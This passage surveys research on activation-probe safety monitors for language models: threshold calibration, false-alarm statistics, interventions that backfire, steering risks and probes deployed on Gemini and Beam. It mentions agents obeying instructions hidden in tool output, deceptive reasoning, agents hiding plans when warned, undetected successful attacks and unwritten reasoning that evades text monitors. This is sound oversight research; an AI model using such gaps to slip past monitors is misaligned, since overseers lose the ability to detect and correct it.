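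Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives general limits on false alarms over repeated checks. If each check has a false-alarm rate of q, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is between q and the smaller of nq and 1. If q is 5 percent and errors are independent, that chance is 40 percent over ten checks and 64 percent over twenty.

The solution is to set the threshold using the most suspicious score in each harmless trace, as Einbinder and colleagues do with the lowest value. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to raise an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold. Its false-alarm rates stayed within target on mathematics and on two collections of harmful responses.

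The monitor's detection rate depended on which score it used. A classifier trained to judge harm token by token caught nearly all harmful responses on one dataset, while a general-purpose safety classifier caught fewer than 80 percent on another. On mathematics, the first correct alarms came about halfway through the solution on average. The study did not measure whether these alarms came before the chance of a correct answer fell sharply.

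These thresholds control the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence that the actual rate is below the target needs a stricter rule. With 372 harmless requests and a 5 percent target, Gao's stricter rule allows 11 to exceed the threshold, while the rule that controls the average allows 17.

The stricter rule also needs a minimum number of harmless examples. To certify a false-alarm rate of α with 95 percent confidence, the number must be at least:

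log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 examples for a rate of 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. The 0.08 percent needed in the base-rate example would require 3,744. The examples must also be independent, so 60 sentences from one trace count as one example.

Gao's experiments show that a probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. One probe predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Other monitors in the same test were set for a 10 percent false-alarm rate, but their actual rates were 19 to 20 percent because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. In another setting, only 23 independent harmless examples were available, too few to certify even a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

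### When an intervention makes things worse

Intervening may do harm even when the predictor is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict when agents would fail at a task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

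| Task and agent model | Success without intervention | With undo and retry | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Questions, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Questions, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Household simulation, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Household simulation, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Household simulation, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

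The result depends on how often intervention rescues a failing run (r), how often it spoils a successful one (d), and how often the agent fails without help (p). Intervention raises the success rate only if:

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on the household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent for Qwen-3-8B, so the break-even failure rate was 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, so intervention helped. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about seven successful runs for each one it recovered, so intervention would help it only if it failed more than about 88 percent of the time.

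These experiments concern task failure, and preventing a serious harm may justify spoiling many successful runs. But r and d matter for safety too, because an agent that receives a warning might hide its plan or abandon a harmless task. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks. If harm occurs once in 1,000 runs, a 50-task pilot has a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful runs. The pilot could measure how much the intervention disrupts harmless work, but researchers would need prompts that often lead to harm to measure how much harm the intervention prevents.

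Steering changes the hidden states that the monitor reads, so the readout may improve while the behaviour stays the same. In Merrill and Srivastava's test, steering lowered the deception rate only modestly. Better steering directions may be easy to find. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, although they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

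Steering along a direction that represents confidence is especially risky. Adding the value axis to Qwen3-8B's hidden states made the model less likely to backtrack, which is often how a model corrects itself. After sentence 4 of the car example, 20 of 100 continuations still end honestly, usually because the model reconsiders. If added confidence stopped the model from reconsidering in 10 of those 20, the chance of deception would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. The model's internal value might rise too, and an overseer who took that as a sign of safety would think the steering had helped. No published study appears to have tested this on deceptive traces.

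### Monitors in use

Google has deployed probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covers only the user's input. A probe applied only to the input can detect a dangerous request, but it cannot show when the model commits to helping.

Kramár and colleagues recommend a two-stage system. It uses the probe's score alone when that score is very low or very high, and a language model checks the rest. Sending 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A similar system cost about one-fiftieth as much as checking everything with Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. The improvements did little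 against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe Reflection AI's probe, a small recurrent network that scores every token the company's Beam model writes as well as every token it reads. They divided long agent traces into requests, actions and explanations, and trained the network on more than a million labels for these parts. Training on these labels located harm more precisely than training on one label per trace, but whole-trace labels were better for detecting whether a trace contained any harm.

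The probe's thresholds were set so that it flagged at most 5 percent of harmless validation traces. On new traces, it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless ones and caught 93.1 percent of the harmful parts, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent. The probe flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. But at that rate, if 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, at most 15 percent of the sessions it flagged would be harmful, even if it caught every harmful one.

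Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Of the attempts, 8.27 percent had succeeded, and 0.56 percent both succeeded and went undetected by the probe. Most alarms came before Beam began its answer, so the probe was mainly responding to the request. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could test against it might do better.

The probe uses little enough computation to run on every token, even when the system withholds text until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced throughput by 4.8 percent when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6 percent when it had its own. Sharing also increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

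In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that monitoring a model's text may become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations.
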